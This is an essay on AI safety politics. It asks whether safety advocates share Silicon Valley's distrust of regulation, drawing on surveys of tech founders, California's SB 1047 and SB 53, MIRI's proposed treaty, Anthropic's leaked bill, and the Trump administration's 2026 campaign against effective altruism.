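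Some other beliefs do depend on the culture. One is that a small group of exceptionally clear thinkers has the best chance of saving the world, and CFAR's own study gives it little support. Another is extreme confidence in long chains of reasoning. Brennan advises being less confident in a conclusion when the argument for it is longer and more abstract, and arithmetic supports this. If an argument has five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 33 percent likely. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe would still justify a great deal of caution about AI, but not certainty that everyone will die.

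The culture probably had most influence on who joined the field. When choosing which participants to focus on or invite back, Salamon mainly looked for people who were good at mathematics or computer science and thought in "MIRI-ish ways", and for people likely to donate or spread the community's ideas. She writes that she was too tired to take much interest in people with other skills, so someone who certified aircraft, for example, might not have been invited back.

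## Does AI safety share Silicon Valley's distrust of the state?

Aircraft certification jobs exist because governments ground uncertified airliners. A cyberlibertarian would oppose similar rules for AI, so if people in AI safety had inherited that outlook, they would probably be reluctant to ask for them. Barbrook and Cameron judged Silicon Valley's politics mostly from magazines, but researchers have since asked many technology founders about their politics directly.

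### What technology founders want from government

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They ran small trial surveys first and registered their predictions in advance. In the last week of February 2017, they approached 4,245 people who had not taken part in the trials. Sixteen percent responded, giving a sample of about 600 American citizens and residents, most of them millionaires. People whose companies had shut down replied less often, so the sample over-represents successful founders and executives.

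On most subjects the founders were firmly on the left. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton, and 82 percent wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. But 82 percent also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted trade unions to have less influence. When the survey offered four combinations of views, most founders chose one that neither party's donors favoured:

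| Government should... | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | 18% | 63% | 3% |
| tax the wealthy but not regulate tightly | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| regulate tightly but not tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% |

Self-interest could explain the founders' dislike of regulation, so the researchers asked half of them whether Uber's higher fares at busy times were fair, and the other half whether florists could fairly charge more on a holiday. In the first group, 93 percent said the higher prices were fair. In the second, 96 percent did, although technology founders gain nothing when florists raise prices. Among Democrats in the general public, 61 percent thought the florists were being unfair.

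Living in California doesn't explain the founders' views, because they differed from those of other groups even within the same areas. Stanford computer science students already held many of the same opinions, while biology students did not. The industry probably attracts people who like markets, wherever they come from. In an interview published by Stanford's business school, the researchers described the founders' approach as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards.

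So the distrust is mainly of regulators. Founders will pay the state's bills, but they don't want it telling companies what to do.

### The politics of safety researchers

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 70 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists leaned left. About 7 percent called themselves libertarians. In a separate survey that year, about 55 percent of roughly 125 alignment researchers identified as progressive and four people as conservative. Rationalists used to be much more libertarian. About a third of respondents to LessWrong's 2011 survey chose that label, nearly as many as chose "liberal".

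This doesn't settle what these people think about regulation, because most of the founders were Democrats too. An EA Forum poll on this question, *polls on de accelerating ai*, received only 39 votes. Of the voters, 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 percent wanted some form of pause now, 21 percent wanted one after a particular event or threshold, and 31 percent wanted other regulation. Five percent wanted to speed AI up. About nine in ten favoured some restraint, whereas only a fifth of the founders wanted tight regulation of business. But people who already want to slow AI down are the most likely to vote in such a poll, so the laws that safety groups have tried to pass are better evidence.

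### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that they were following it
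- keep the ability to shut the model down completely
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a disaster, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.

Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed it. So did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Some opponents made an argument that didn't depend on disliking government. They said developers can't control what people do with a model that anyone can download, so the bill might have ended such releases and hurt the university researchers who rely on them.

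Anthropic took a position between the two sides. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator from the bill and to rely mainly on penalties after harm occurred. The legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and in August Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which Anthropic had endorsed. The largest developers must now publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Companies largely decide what their frameworks require, and one that breaks its own risks a fine of up to $1 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. The law doesn't require audits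 or impose a general duty to hold back a dangerous model.

Wiener is best known for laws that stop cities from blocking new housing, and many effective altruists agree with him about that too. Yudkowsky still thought in 2008 that regulators were usually too cautious. People like these may share much of the founders' general suspicion of regulation but make an exception for AI because they think it, unlike housing, could kill everyone. If so, they have in a sense inherited Silicon Valley's distrust of the state, but the case for regulating AI doesn't depend on that distrust.

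### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Bengio signed, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Only governments could enforce such a ban, although the statement didn't specify who would.

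MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, supplied the missing details the next month in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. Governments would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and track any cluster of computers more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost very roughly half a million dollars. Some research into more efficient training would become illegal, because better methods would let people build dangerous models with less computing power.

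In 1999 Yudkowsky advised his supporters to evade any regulation of AI and perhaps to move abroad. In 2023 he wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike, a position very far from cyberlibertarianism.

The obvious objection to the treaty is that it requires too much trust in governments. Inspectors who can examine every large cluster of chips can also learn what companies and universities are doing with them. A government might also ban private superintelligence while building its own in secret, much as the Soviet Union made biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. A libertarian would have good reasons to worry about this even if the danger from AI were real.

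### Anthropic's leaked bill

People who work on safety inside companies have often settled for promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Sixteen companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies faced no legal penalty for breaking these promises, and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause shows how easily a company can abandon such a commitment.

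A law would be harder for a company to abandon, but the company can also try to write it. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

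Suppose officials believed that a new model had a 1 percent chance of helping somebody start a pandemic within five years. Most people would find that risk intolerable, but a judge might well decide that it wasn't imminent. Anthropic's bill would put the burden of proof on the government, rather than on the manufacturer as aviation rules do. The company made a similar request in 2024, when it asked California to rely on penalties after harm had occurred. Unlicensed evaluators would add to the problem, since a developer might be able to choose a lenient one.

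Even so, nobody who thought government should keep out of digital technology would draft a bill that let a court block an AI model. The draft looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying, in which a company accepts regulation but wants it to be light, predictable and the same in every state. Companies know things about their models that legislators don't, which is a reason to consult them but not to let them set the standard they will have to meet. The safety advocates who attacked the bill evidently agreed, and on this issue they were further from the founders in the 2017 survey than Anthropic was.

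### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Investors had opposed safety advocates for years before the federal government did. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI laws. That October David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would burden its smaller rivals. The charge does not fit SB 53 well, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

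In mid-September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the subsequent calls for a slowdown, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 16 September an account linked to the department added that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior department official, traced the push for AI safety to an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that "the whole thing is a hoax". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

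A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it accused effective altruism of putting "shrimp over families" and named Amodei among the people who had built the movement. That exaggerates his role, since the movement began in Oxford and Amodei says he isn't a member. Scribner notes, however, that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to it. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, answered that the movement had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 a life, which is a good reply to the line about shrimp but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

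Curi and Caputo also write that the White House and its allies think Anthropic employs too many "strange Californians". Barbrook and Cameron described Californians who wanted the state to leave technology alone, but the administration applies its own version of the inheritance argument to Californians who it thinks want the state to interfere.

The administration's practical objection is about China. The Pentagon's top AI officer called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That objection would be serious if the United States stopped alone, but industry leaders had urged a coordinated slowdown, and MIRI's treaty would also bind China. Forlini adds that officials fear a slowdown could sink the stock market. The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent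 of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

One of the administration's complaints does involve distrust of the state. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. The dispute began earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Many people who want strong regulators also oppose mass surveillance, so the refusal isn't specifically cyberlibertarian. Hegseth's side can still fairly ask why a company should decide what an elected government may do. Congress could take the decision away from both the company and the Pentagon by passing a law on the two uses.

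### Silicon Valley's new interest in the state

AI safety is harder to compare with Silicon Valley if the industry's view of government has changed. American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (2025), by a writer who identifies with the industry, argues that it has. Technologists now set up think tanks in Washington, campaign in San Francisco's elections and take jobs in the administration. In this account, they have moved from Jefferson's suspicion of central power towards Alexander Hamilton's wish for a capable national government.

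The essay also questions whether the industry was ever truly libertarian, since only 24 percent of the founders in the 2017 survey wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans in the general public. But the survey question described a state that provides only defence and police, and a founder can reject that and still oppose nearly every business regulation. The public's answers are also odd, because 90 percent of the same Democrats favoured taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes, so about a third of them must have agreed with both. Democratic donors may be a better comparison, and only 5 percent of them agreed with the minimal state.

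The change in behaviour is real, however, so asking for government action no longer separates AI safety from the rest of the industry, but the two still ask for different things. Technology companies want contracts, faster permits and fewer restrictions. Andreessen Horowitz has also lobbied for a federal law to override state AI rules, which would use one government to restrain others. Safety campaigners want governments to stop companies from doing something profitable. Anthropic's leaked bill combines elements of both agendas, since it would let a court block a model and also override some state laws.

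American Affairs also reports that founders were almost twice as likely as the public to think that every change eventually turns out well, and almost three times as likely to see no built-in conflict between citizens, companies and government. A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence has to reject both beliefs.

The essay places effective altruists among the groups that work with government and think it basically functions. That description was reasonable in late 2024, but the attitude is risky under an administration whose president calls the danger from AI a hoax. A federal licensing agency run by people who agreed with him could approve every model it reviewed, and companies could then cite its approval as proof of safety.
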